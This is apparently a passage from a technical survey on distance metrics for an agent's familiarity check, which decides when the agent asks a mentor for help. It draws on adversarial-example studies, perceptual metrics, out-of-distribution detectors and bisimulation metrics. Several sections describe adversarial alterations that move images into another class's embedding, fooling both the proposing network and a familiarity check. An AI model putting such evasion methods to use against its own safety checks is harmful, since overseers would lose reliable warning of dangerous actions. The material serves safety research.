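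Tramèr and colleagues use a simplified task to explain why a network like Zhang's should do so well on new test digits while ignoring differences that people can see. The human label is the sign of a number x₁, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second number, x₂, is +1 or −1. Its sign matches the label barely more than half the time in general, but almost always in a cleaned-up data set. A classifier that uses only x₂ is therefore nearly perfect on the data set, and its answer stays the same when every number changes by up to 0.99. But changing x₁ by 0.6 can flip its sign, and therefore the human label, without changing the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as a real example. It is probably a weak clue to whether a digit in general is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, even under L_∞ changes of 0.4.

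Whether an agent can rely on the separation therefore depends on which states can occur. An agent that only receives centred digits from a well-behaved scanner might never meet a label-changing image close to one it knows. If anyone can submit an arbitrary image file, the separation of the data set offers no protection, because someone can blend a 3 gradually into a 5, and somewhere along the way the label that most people give must switch between two almost identical images. If a wrong label means certain catastrophe, no moderate L is large enough for that pair. Images near the switch are likely to be ambiguous, so a payoff that reflected people's uncertainty would change more gradually, but using pixel distance doesn't guarantee this.

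### People also misjudge slightly changed photographs

MNIST is an unusually simple data set, and the perturbations usually applied to it are large. Much smaller changes to photographs can alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite Sharif and colleagues (2018), who found that L_∞ changes of 25/255, or 0.098, to CIFAR-10 images reliably misled people. This is just inside the radius of 0.106, at which CIFAR-10 classes are still far enough apart that a perfectly robust classifier would be possible. They also cite Co and colleagues (2018), who gave a cat the appearance of a shower curtain with a change of 16/255, although a random change of that size has no meaning to a viewer.

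The standard benchmark for CIFAR-10 uses changes of 8/255, about a seventh of the separation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that withstood a standard set of attacks of this size on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake. The rest showed no clear object of the original class.

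The invalid images amount to about 7% of the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify 90.46% of all the attacked images correctly, assuming they would make no errors on the 7,371 images that the network got right. The estimate comes from a small study with three raters, all members of the research team. Every rater's accuracy was at least 21% higher on the same photographs before the attack, so the poor quality of CIFAR-10 images explains only part of the errors. The study may also miss some label changes, because it looked only at images that fooled one network, and the attacks targeted that network rather than people.

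The same effect appeared in a bigger experiment with larger photographs. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used neural networks to alter ImageNet photographs within a fixed L_2 distance. They showed the photographs to 119 people for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Each photograph had 150,528 brightness values, so an L_2 distance of 30 is an average change of about 20 per value on a scale of 0 to 255.

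Neither random changes of this size nor changes generated with an ordinary network affected what people saw. But with changes generated using a network trained to resist adversarial examples, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category at a distance of 30. When these changes targeted a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Mixing in parts of a real photograph from the target category had no such effect within the same distance.

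A mentor could look at a photograph for longer than the participants did, but the effect hardly changed when Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. They do not claim that every photograph has such a neighbour for every category. Their comparison of random and chosen changes shows that the direction of a change can matter more than its size, and an L_p norm measures only the size.

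These findings do not mean that all small changes are dangerous. Of the 2,629 attacked images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, 1,902 still counted as valid. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still describes the perturbations that fool networks as essentially imperceptible to humans, and networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision. If nobody chooses the agent's inputs maliciously, changes in the harmful directions may be very rare. But if the guarantee must hold for every image someone could submit, even 8/255 is too large a threshold on CIFAR-10.

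### Photographs of the same thing are far apart

With a smaller threshold, hardly any photograph would count as familiar. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph, an L_2 change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another, a change of 22. These distances are small because the animals take up only a small part of the picture. The threshold would have to be below 19 to avoid extending the label "goldfinch" to the pineapple picture, but the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130, according to Gaziv and colleagues.

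Many harmless changes are also larger than 19. Brightening every pixel of a photograph this size by a tenth of the full range moves it an L_2 distance of 38.8, about twice as far as replacing the goldfinch. The L_∞ distance for the same change is only 0.1, but L_∞ is large for other harmless changes. If a picture of a white fence against a dark hedge shifts sideways by one pixel, some pixels at the edges of the fence go from dark to light, and the L_∞ distance is close to its maximum of 1.

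Goodfellow found similar conflicts on MNIST. He searched for the closest pairs of different digits under several norms, leaving out the digit 1 because many 1s look like 7s. Under the L_0, L_1 and L_2 norms, some pairs of different digits are closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. For example, one 7 and one 9 are only 3.21 apart in L_2 distance, while a haze that changes every pixel by 0.3 moves a digit by 8.4. The noisy copy is close under the L_∞ norm, but so are the label-changing digits of Tramèr and colleagues. Goodfellow notes that L_0 and L_1 can do better on other examples, so the best norm depends on the kind of change.

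Under an ideal distance, every image would be closer to all images with the same human label than to any image with a different label. Tramèr et al. prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. L_p norms are far from this ideal, since they put some images with different labels close together and many images with the same label far apart. Lowering the threshold reduces the danger from the different-label pairs but makes the same-label pairs even less useful to the agent.

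A large enough collection of stored photographs could in principle fill the gaps, since the nearest of many photographs is closer than a typical one. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images of one natural category vary in only about 20 dimensions, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so this would take fewer photographs than the number of pixels suggests. But even in 20 dimensions, with a typical distance of 130 and a threshold of 19, covering one category would take very roughly (130/19)^20, or about 5 × 10^16, photographs. That is far more than the 257,748 training images Restricted ImageNet has for all nine of its classes.

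An agent with such a strict threshold would accept near-copies of what it had already seen, such as successive frames from a fixed camera pointed at a still scene. It would ask the mentor about almost all other photographs.

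## Distances meant to capture meaning: perceptual metrics, embeddings and novelty detectors

Pixel distance counts harmless changes, such as a brighter exposure, as large, so an agent using it asks its mentor about almost every new photograph. The obvious remedy is a semantic distance, which is small exactly when competent people would treat two inputs alike for the task. Nobody can compute this distance directly, since it depends on what the mentor would do. Researchers approximate it with neural networks and check the result against people's judgements of which images look alike.

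But how alike two inputs look does not determine whether they require the same action. Two scans can look identical to most viewers although only one shows a hairline fracture, while a red traffic light looks very different at noon and at midnight but requires the same action. Similarity also depends on the purpose. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. The answer is the red square for an agent that sorts objects by colour and the blue circle for one that sorts them by shape.

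They add that human judgements of similarity may not form a metric. The regret bound could still hold, since its proof requires only a yes-or-no similarity relation, but that relation has to fit the mentor's task.

### LPIPS: a distance between network features

Zhang and his co-authors built LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which became the most widely used perceptual metric. It compares two images x and x₀ in four steps:

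1. A neural network that has already learned another task, usually classifying photographs, processes both images.
2. At each of several layers, the network computes a list of numbers, called features, for every position in the image. LPIPS scales each list to length 1.
3. At each position, LPIPS subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight, squares the results and adds them up.
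4. It averages these sums over all positions in a layer and adds the layers together.

In symbols,

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / (H_l · W_l)) · Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ^l_{hw} − ŷ^l_{0hw})‖²,

where l is the layer, H_l and W_l are its height and width in positions, ŷ are the scaled features, and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its weight. The weights w_l come from human judgements. For VGG, one of the networks in the study, there are 1,472 of them.

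LPIPS violates the triangle inequality because it sums squared differences. If three images' features lie at roughly equal steps along a line, the LPIPS distance between the outer two is about four times the distance between neighbors, while the triangle inequality allows at most twice. The square root of LPIPS is the Euclidean distance between two long feature vectors, which is a pseudometric on images because different images can have the same features.

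To collect the judgements, the researchers showed people a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, shifts, compression and the output of image-processing software. People made about 484,000 choices, spending around three seconds on each. The researchers chose small patches to limit the influence of high-level meaning, so LPIPS is designed to measure similarity in appearance.

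Guessing would agree with people's choices 50% of the time. Before any fitting of weights, the scores were:

| Distance | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Pixels, L_2 | 63.2% |
| SSIM and FSIM, older formulas that compare local image structure | 63.1% and 63.8% |
| Features of three classification networks | 67.0% to 68.9% |
| One person compared with the others | 73.9% |

A metric can score higher than the last figure. If four of five people prefer one version, a metric that picks it scores 80%, while a randomly chosen person scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on average. Network features closed about half of the gap between pixel distance's score and a typical person's.

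Fitting the weights raised agreement by a further 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network, on the output of real image-processing software, which the researchers had kept out of the fitting. When they used the judgements to adjust the whole network, agreement rose on the kinds of distortion in the training data but fell on the real software. A familiarity check has to work on inputs that nobody foresaw, so this result is a reason not to fit a distance too closely to one collection of judgements.

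### DreamSim: comparing whole images

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, collected human similarity judgments on whole images rather than patches. They used a text-to-image model to generate 100,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two variations from the same prompt, such as two other pictures of the same kind of animal in different poses. Participants chose the variation that looked more like the reference. Over ten rounds, the researchers dropped every triplet on which participants disagreed, then kept the 20,019 that had at least six unanimous votes.

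DreamSim joins three large vision models' embeddings of an image into one vector. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This distance agreed with people on 90.8% of the test triplets before any tuning, and on 96.16% after the researchers tuned a small share of the models' parameters on the training triplets.

This score cannot be compared with the figures for LPIPS, because the filter removed about four-fifths of the triplets. It shows that DreamSim predicts judgements that everyone agrees on. The inputs that matter most for safety lie near the point where the mentor's action changes, and people probably agree less there.

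The tuning brought the models closer to people's judgements in the LPIPS data but further from those in THINGS, a collection of comparisons between categories of objects. Fu and colleagues conclude that people's automatic judgements follow appearance more than category. Of all the changes they tested, flipping the reference image had the least effect on DreamSim's choices. That may suit an image search, but a driver has to turn the opposite way if a road sign that points left is flipped.

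### Why agreement with people does not bound L

Even a distance that agreed with people on every triplet would put no limit on L, because each judgement only ranks distances from one reference image. Squaring every distance would leave all the rankings unchanged. But if the loss from reusing advice grows in proportion to the original distance d, the loss divided by d² grows without limit as d shrinks, so no finite L works for the squared distance.

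A designer could try to avoid this by choosing the threshold ε directly, since the familiarity check only needs a yes or no answer. But the same ε must then work for every stored state. For example, with invented numbers, a mentor's advice about an empty motorway might carry over to every scene within 0.5 of it, while advice about a scan with a borderline spot might carry over only to scans within 0.02. Triplets can't be used to detect this difference, because each triplet only compares distances from a single reference.

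Both teams also ran an experiment that resembles the familiarity check more closely. They showed people an image and a distorted version for a second or less each and asked whether the two were the same. People answered "same" for 27.9% of the distorted pairs in the LPIPS study and 20.4% in the DreamSim study. A threshold at the limit of what people notice would reject almost every harmless variation that the agent was supposed to recognize, and it would still be unsafe if a barely visible spot determines the treatment.

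### Clusters and the covering number

The strongest reason to use embeddings anyway is that they could reduce the number of questions needed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how training a classifier tends to gather the features of each class into a cluster. Two photographs of goldfinches can then have similar embeddings even if they are far apart in pixel distance.

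Suppose an agent's possible inputs form 1,000 clusters in an embedding, each with a diameter of at most ε and a single right action. Once the agent has asked about one state in a cluster, every other state there is familiar whenever the agent proposes the right action. The familiarity check therefore makes the agent ask at most 1,000 questions when its proposed action is correct, however many pixels the images have. With pixel distance, the agent would need far more stored examples for a single category of photographs.

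The reduction in queries comes from the clusters, not from having fewer coordinates. The settings that Plaut and colleagues recommend depend on the number of dimensions, so with a 512-coordinate embedding the agent would ask for help on 98% of the steps in a billion-step run. To benefit from the clusters, a designer would have to use an estimate of the covering number to choose ε and how many training queries to allow.

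A small covering number is not enough by itself, because a network that computed the same embedding for every input would need only one ball. The clusters must also separate inputs that need different actions. They can fail to do this if someone alters an input to move it into the wrong cluster, or if the network never learned the relevant difference.

### Images that look different but share an embedding

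Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took pairs of unrelated photographs, a source and a guide, and altered the source slightly so that its features inside a network came close to those of the guide. No colour value changed by more than 10 on a scale of 255. With natural photographs, they never found the guide visible in the altered source. The network CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of 100 pairs. For the other networks, the figure was between 97% and 100%.

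The change in the distances matters more here than the change in the label. In 92% of cases, the distance in CaffeNet's features between the altered image and its source was greater than the average distance between two images of the source's class. For 71% to 91% of the pairs, depending on the network, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. By two statistical tests, the altered images' features were also about as typical of the region around the guide as those of nearby natural images.

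Under pixel distance, the driving agent was protected because a small change to a stop sign could bring it only slightly closer to a stored "drive on" scene. These results show that an embedding distance does not give this protection unless the designer builds such a limit into the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the embedding distance to the "drive on" scene is 1.0 for the original stop sign and 0.05 for the altered one. If driving on means certain catastrophe, L must be at least 1 for the original picture and at least 20 for the altered one.

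An agent is especially vulnerable if it uses the same network to propose actions and check familiarity, because one alteration can both cause a wrong proposal and make the picture look familiar. Separate networks might help. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually not as the guide's class. If the proposing network outputs "drive on" but the checking network doesn't place the picture near the guide, the agent asks for help. Someone who knew both networks could look for an alteration that works on both.

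All the networks in this study date from 2015 or earlier, but in 2026 Salvatore and colleagues still described current networks as far less robust than people.

Some perceptual distances require no training. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023) compute one by solving a weighted least-squares problem for the images at hand. This leaves no learned features to manipulate, but the distance still measures how alike two images look.

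### Features that omit what the task needs

Embeddings can also fail without deliberate interference. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, because nothing in the training had required the network to separate them. A standard test for unfamiliar features had an AUROC of 0.537 at telling the dogs from the training classes. The AUROC is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen dog as less familiar than a randomly chosen input from the training classes, so guessing would score 0.5.

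Whether such an overlap is dangerous depends on the mentor's actions. A driving agent should brake for both cats and dogs, so it loses nothing by confusing them. An agent that treats pets for fleas can do serious harm by confusing them, because permethrin, a common treatment for dogs, can kill a cat. It might make that mistake if it has learned only about dogs, whereas if it has learned only about cats, it would give a dog the milder cat product, with little effect. A metric is symmetric, so the distance between the two animals is the same in both cases, even though the harm from reusing the advice differs. Local generalization has to hold in both directions, so the more dangerous one determines L.

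Semantic caches for language models raise the same problem with text. A semantic cache saves time and money by storing earlier prompts and reusing their answers. When a new prompt arrives, the system computes its embedding and finds the closest stored prompt. If the distance is below a threshold, it returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it calls the language model and stores the new prompt and answer. This procedure has the same structure as the familiarity check, with the language model in the role of the mentor.

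Suppose the cache holds an answer to "What is the maximum daily dose of this drug for an adult?" Two new prompts arrive, with invented distances:

- "What is the maximum daily dose of this drug for a child?" is 0.04 away, because only one word differs.
- "How much of this medicine can a grown-up safely take in a day?" is 0.12 away, although the stored answer is right for it.

Any threshold that lets the system reuse the answer for the paraphrase also lets it give the adult dose for the child. If that error is certain to be catastrophic, L must be at least 25. At a threshold of 0.12, L · ε is then 3, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. A designer can require the drug and the patient's age group to match exactly before comparing embeddings, but this again requires knowing in advance which differences are dangerous.

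### Novelty detectors as distances

An out-of-distribution detector is the most readily available tool for recognizing unfamiliar inputs, and many detectors are distances under another name. A common one uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a centre relative to how widely the data vary in that direction. For each class c in the training data, it computes the average feature vector μ_c, and it gives a new input x with features e(x) the score

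s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class centre. If it falls below a threshold, the detector flags the input.

The detector accepts an input near *any* class, whereas the familiarity check of Plaut and colleagues considers only stored states paired with the proposed action. If the X-ray agent proposed a biopsy for a 3.1 mm spot, the detector would accept the spot because it is close to the stored 3.0 mm one, even though the mentor's answer for that one was "ignore".

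A designer can fix this by using a separate centre for each action. The agent then acts only if the present state is within ε of the centre for the proposed action, and the mentor has approved that action in some state also within ε of that centre. By the triangle inequality, the two states are at most 2ε apart, so the loss from a mistake is at most 2Lε. This fix works only if local generalization holds for the distance between features, which Plaut and colleagues left open.

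Among detectors that do not measure distance to known inputs, the most common kind flags an input when a classifier assigns a low probability to its most likely label. Li and colleagues point out that this measures uncertainty about which known label fits, so the detector flags familiar inputs that are ambiguous and accepts unfamiliar ones that the classifier confidently mislabels. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane as one of them with high confidence.

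They also tested larger networks that had learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They took four such networks and three collections of images from outside those classes, and for each combination they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of known and new images. The classifier had an unfair advantage because it learned from examples of the images it was supposed to detect, yet it still could not clearly separate the two groups on the difficult collections. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses these features. This is slightly overstated, because a more flexible classifier might find a boundary that a linear one cannot.

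Their other result bears more directly on the choice of a metric. Using only the directions in feature space that best revealed a given collection of new images raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For two of the four networks, both vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the classifier with the unfair advantage. But the useful directions were different for each collection, and the ones that helped most with one made the detector worse at recognizing the others. The features contained much of the necessary information, but the right way to weight them depended on which new images would arrive. Someone designing an encoding for X-rays has the same problem if they don't know the threshold at which spots become dangerous.

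Li and colleagues want a detector to recognize whether an input comes from a different distribution, and they conclude that such detectors test for something else. They report that larger models, more data, ensembles of networks and training on sample outliers do not solve the problem. Local generalization has a different requirement, which is that the mentor's advice carries over to the new input. A dog is a new kind of input for the driving agent that knows only cats, yet the advice to brake is still right. Two scans from the same hospital can come from the same distribution and still need different treatment. A detector could therefore score perfectly and still violate local generalization, or score poorly and be safe for a particular task.

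The overlap between cats and dogs shows that some standard feature distances fail whenever a task depends on a difference the network never learned. To settle the open question for a given task, researchers would have to take many pairs of inputs, apply the mentor's action for one input to the other, and divide the resulting loss by the distance between them. The largest ratio would give a lower bound on L.

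### Experiments on when to ask for help

A detector with an imperfect score might still be good enough to decide when an agent should ask for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025), which Plaut co-wrote, introduces a benchmark for such decisions. A novice agent that has mastered one set of tasks faces a different set, and at every step a coordination rule gives control either to the novice or to an expert who performs well on the new tasks. The 19 environments include grid mazes, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks. A rule may use the novice's internal features, so the benchmark can test novelty detectors. It can also test a rule that asks at random with a fixed probability.

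For each step under the expert's control, the agent loses a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. At α = 1, an agent that always hands over control earns about zero reward, and at α = 0 there is no penalty for asking for help. The researchers scored each rule over a range of values of α, so a rule could not succeed by always asking or never asking.

The designer has to choose the rule, including any threshold, before the novice has worked with the expert or seen the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the novice working with the expert on new tasks. They train a weaker copy of the novice on only a few tasks, let the real novice play the expert, and test candidate rules on this pair. The method requires some knowledge of how badly the real novice will do on the new tasks, but it is a practical way to choose ε when L is unknown.

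Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 learned rules for asking the expert. No method was consistently the best, and all of them fell well short of a near-optimal rule that the researchers found by training directly on the new tasks with the expert present. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the simple class of rules that the methods considered, not to the simulated test for choosing among them.

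The benchmark measures average reward over many episodes, each starting fresh. A rule that avoids many questions but fails badly once in a thousand episodes can score well on it. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply payoffs, so a single certain catastrophe reduces the agent's chance of survival to zero.

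## Distances between states of the environment

Metrics based on raw pixels, embeddings and novelty detectors all compare observations, which are what the agent's sensors record. Whether an action is safe depends on the underlying state of the environment, which includes where things are, how fast they are moving, and which mistakes the agent could still undo. A designer could try to measure the distance between states instead.

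### What an image leaves out

Nearly identical states can look very different. A car 40 m behind a stationary lorry is in almost the same state at noon as at midnight if its speed is the same, although nearly every pixel in an image of the scene would differ.

Very different states can also look the same. A photograph taken 40 m behind the lorry does not show the car's speed. If the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s every second, it needs less than 2 m to stop from 5 m/s but 39 m to stop from 25 m/s, so at the higher speed the driver has to brake at once. Any distance computed from single photographs is zero between these two states. If the mentor continues at 5 m/s and the agent copies this action at 25 m/s, the car crashes, so local generalization fails for every L.

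A second photograph taken a moment later would show the speed, but no photograph of the road would show worn brake pads. Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming total observability, meaning the agent observes the complete state. They list this assumption as a limitation of their work.

### A braking car

Local generalization can fail even if the agent knows the exact state. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle and the agent decides ten times a second whether to continue or brake. The stopping distance is 20²/(2 · 8) = 25 m, and each decision to continue uses up 2 m. Continuing is therefore safe if the obstacle is at least 27 m away and fatal if it is any closer, because less than 25 m will then remain. The catastrophe happens at this decision, not at the impact, because the agent can't prevent the crash afterwards.

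Let the distance between two states be the difference between their distances to the obstacle, in metres. A mentor who brakes at the last safe moment continues at 27.00 m and brakes at 26.99 m. If the agent reuses "continue" from the first state in the second, the payoff falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1 cm. Two states on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close together, so the ratio of lost payoff to distance has no upper bound, and no finite L works.

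A cautious mentor might brake whenever the obstacle is less than 40 m away. Every state where this mentor continues is then at least 13 m from every state where continuing is fatal. Between 27 m and 40 m the agent may continue where the mentor would brake, but both actions are safe there, so the left side of the inequality is zero. An L of 1/13 per metre is therefore enough.

With a threshold ε of 5 m, the agent reuses "continue" only down to 35 m. It never adds its own decisions to the list of approved states, so this limit cannot move closer to the obstacle. On an approach that starts at 100 m, the familiarity check leads to 16 questions if every proposal is right, 11 while the car continues and 5 while it brakes.

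The two cases have the same road and the same distance and differ only in the mentor. The road also affects L. On a wet road where the car brakes at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 33.3 m and continuing becomes fatal below 35.3 m. The cautious mentor's gap shrinks from 13 m to 4.7 m, and L rises from 0.08 to 0.21 per metre. A threshold of 5 m, which was safe on the dry road, now lets the agent continue at 35.2 m and crash.

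A cautious mentor can thus have the same effect as a better metric. In the X-ray example, an encoding with a jump at the danger threshold reduced the smallest L from 2 to 0.18. A mentor who orders a biopsy for every spot above 2.0 mm, instead of 3.0 mm, achieves the same with sizes measured in plain millimetres. The designer does not need to know the threshold, as long as the mentor leaves a margin around it.

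But the margin can add risk. Each additional biopsy carries a 1% risk of catastrophe that ignoring the spot would have avoided. Braking early is perfectly safe and only makes the car stop up to 15 m short of the obstacle. The regret bound does not include the added risk from biopsies, because it compares the agent with the mentor and not with the best possible policy.

### Bisimulation metrics

A designer could derive the distance from the consequences of actions instead of choosing coordinates such as metres. This is the idea behind bisimulation, a concept from the theory of concurrent computer processes. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states. A tiny change in one probability can break this condition, so *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012;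 first presented in 2004) replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance that is zero exactly for bisimilar states.

In their setting, action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 and leads to a next state drawn from a distribution P(s, a). The bisimulation metric is the smallest d that satisfies

d(s, s') = max_a [ c_R · |r(s, a) − r(s', a)| + c_T · W_d(P(s, a), P(s', a)) ].

The positive weights c_R and c_T add up to at most 1. W_d is the Wasserstein (or Kantorovich) distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where d(u, v) is the distance from state u to state v.

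Since d appears on both sides of the equation, Ferns and colleagues compute it in rounds. They start with a distance of zero between all states and substitute this into the right side, which gives a distance based only on immediate rewards. Each further round substitutes the latest distance and adds the consequences one step later. After n rounds the error is at most c_T^n, so with c_T = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough for an error below 0.01.

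Now let the reward be the payoff μ(s, a). The Wasserstein term is never negative, so for every action a,

c_R · |μ(s, a) − μ(s', a)| ≤ d(s, s').

Dividing by c_R shows that the payoffs are Lipschitz with constant 1/c_R in any environment. For an optimal mentor, local generalization follows with constant 2/c_R. The same argument applied to the other term shows that the Wasserstein distance between an action's next-state distributions in s and s' is at most d(s, s')/c_T.

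The metric corrects both faults of comparing images. With c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9, the states at 27.00 m and 26.99 m are at least 0.1 apart, because continuing has payoff 1 in one and 0 in the other. An L of 10 is then enough even for the mentor who brakes at the last moment. The noon and midnight scenes behind the lorry are at distance 0 if the light affects neither the payoffs nor the car's motion.

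The metric also separates 29.00 m from 28.99 m, by at least 0.09, because one more decision to continue leads to the pair at the threshold. A difference k steps ahead is multiplied by c_T^k, so consequences many steps ahead barely affect the distance. This would be a serious fault if the payoff reflected a catastrophe only at impact, perhaps hundreds of decisions after it became inevitable. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) concerns metrics without this discounting.

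### Learning the metric without a model

Computing the metric requires information that would already solve the agent's problem. Ferns and colleagues assume a fixed and known environment, but a designer who knew μ(s, a) for every state and action could have the agent take the safest action, without a mentor or a metric. The amount of computation also grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so 100 m of road recorded to the centimetre, which has 10,000 positions, already gives a factor of 10^16. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012), by the same researchers, extends the definition to infinite and continuous state spaces, but an agent still needs the environment's rewards and transitions to compute the metric.

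One response is to approximate the bisimulation distance from experience. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control, which trains a neural network to encode each observation as a list of numbers. Training moves the distance between two encodings towards the bisimulation distance, using observed rewards and a learned model of what happens next. The aim is to discard every detail irrelevant to control.

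*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tested encodings of this kind in a simulated maze with random noise added to the observations. It concluded that they mainly keep the features the reward depends on, and that training is not guaranteed to merge all equivalent states. The danger for the agent is that the encoding loses a feature that the reward does not reflect.

An encoding that keeps only what affects the reward would be exactly right if the reward were the payoff, but the agent never observes payoffs. Suppose the agent learns its encoding from a reward for arriving on time. As long as worn brakes do not delay any journey in the training data, nothing pushes the network to distinguish a car with worn brakes from one with good brakes. To learn the difference, it needs examples of brakes failing, which are the catastrophes the agent is supposed to avoid.

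A simulator can supply such examples without harm, and this works well for cars, but only for dangers that the simulator's designers included. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet situations outside any controlled setting they were trained in.

Some learned versions have a more specific problem. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains an encoder to match an on-policy metric from Castro (2020), which averages over the actions a particular policy takes, whereas the original metric takes the maximum over all actions. An on-policy metric is easier to learn because it needs no data on actions the policy avoids.

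The on-policy metric would be dangerous for local generalization. Suppose the policy is the mentor's and the reward is the payoff. The mentor who brakes at the last moment brakes at 26.99 m and continues at 27.00 m. Every payoff from either state onward is 1, so the on-policy distance between the two states is zero, yet reusing "continue" at 26.99 m is fatal. Using the mentor who brakes from 40 m does not help, because all states from which that mentor stops safely are also at distance zero from each other. The on-policy metric compares the outcomes of taking the right action in each state, but the inequality is about taking one state's right action in another state.

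In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual metric for fixing the weights of rewards and later consequences in advance. They also find that its definition of the reward gap is too imprecise to represent some distinct situations, and they propose a revised metric with an adaptive weight. In the derivation above, the Lipschitz constant is 1/c_R, so changing c_R during training would also change the guarantee.

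Research on learned metrics continues, for example in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) and in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), a large-scale study of environments with distracting details.

### Outcomes need a distance too

When the agent must also earn reward, Plaut and colleagues apply local generalization to the next state:

TV(P(s, π^m(s)), P(s, π^m(s'))) ≤ L · d(s, s').

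Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of states. If two actions each have only one possible outcome, the TV between their outcome distributions is 0 when the outcomes are identical and 1 when they differ at all.

The cautious driver satisfied the payoff version with L = 1/13 but violates this one. At 39.99 m the mentor brakes, and a tenth of a second later the car is 38.03 m from the obstacle at 19.2 m/s. If the agent instead reuses "continue" from 40.00 m, the car is 37.99 m away at 20 m/s. Both outcomes are harmless but different, so the total variation is 1 for two states only 1 cm apart. Moving the states closer together does not reduce it, so again no finite L works.

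Random variation in the car's motion would bring the total variation below 1, but the gap between braking and continuing would still not shrink to zero as the two states approached 40 m from either side. If the car records its distance only to the centimetre, L = 100 per metre is enough. But L · ε is then below 1 only when ε is below 1 cm, so the agent recognizes only exact repeats.

Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the outcomes are, but it requires a distance between states, called the ground distance. One candidate is the difference between the two states' stopping margins, where the stopping margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop. Another equals 1 if the car can still stop before the obstacle in only one of the two states, and 0 otherwise. The table compares braking with continuing under each ground distance.

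| Distance between the two outcomes | At 39.99 m, where continuing is harmless | At 26.99 m, where continuing is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein, from the stopping margin | 2 m | 2 m |
| Wasserstein, from whether the car can still stop | 0 | 1 |

Under the stopping margin, a mistaken decision to continue counts as a distance of 2 m wherever it happens. The stopping margin is more informative than total variation, but it does not distinguish the harmless case from the fatal one, and there is still no finite L. Only the last ground distance restores the result for the cautious driver, with L = 1/13 as before. To define it, the designer has to know which states are already lost.

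Ferns and colleagues point out that total variation is a Wasserstein distance with every pair of distinct states at ground distance 1. It therefore applies the trivial distance to outcomes. They compared a metric based on total variation with one based on the Wasserstein distance in a grid of 25 cells, merging cells less than ε apart. When later rewards had a high weight, the total variation metric jumped from merging nothing to merging everything as ε grew. It was also 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute than the Wasserstein metric.

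Plaut and colleagues still have a good reason to use total variation. It bounds the probability that the agent ends up in a different state from the mentor, so their proof can allow for a loss of up to 1 in reward at every remaining step after that happens, without assuming anything about how reward varies between states. With Wasserstein distance, the agent may end up in a slightly different state at every step, and the proof would need to show that slightly different states have similar futures. Ferns and colleagues prove a similar result for their own metric. If c_T is at least the discount factor for future rewards, the best achievable long-term rewards from two states differ by at most d(s, s')/c_R. But this result applies to discounted rewards under an optimal policy, whereas Plaut and colleagues compare undiscounted totals for the agent and a possibly imperfect mentor.

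### Kernels in safe exploration

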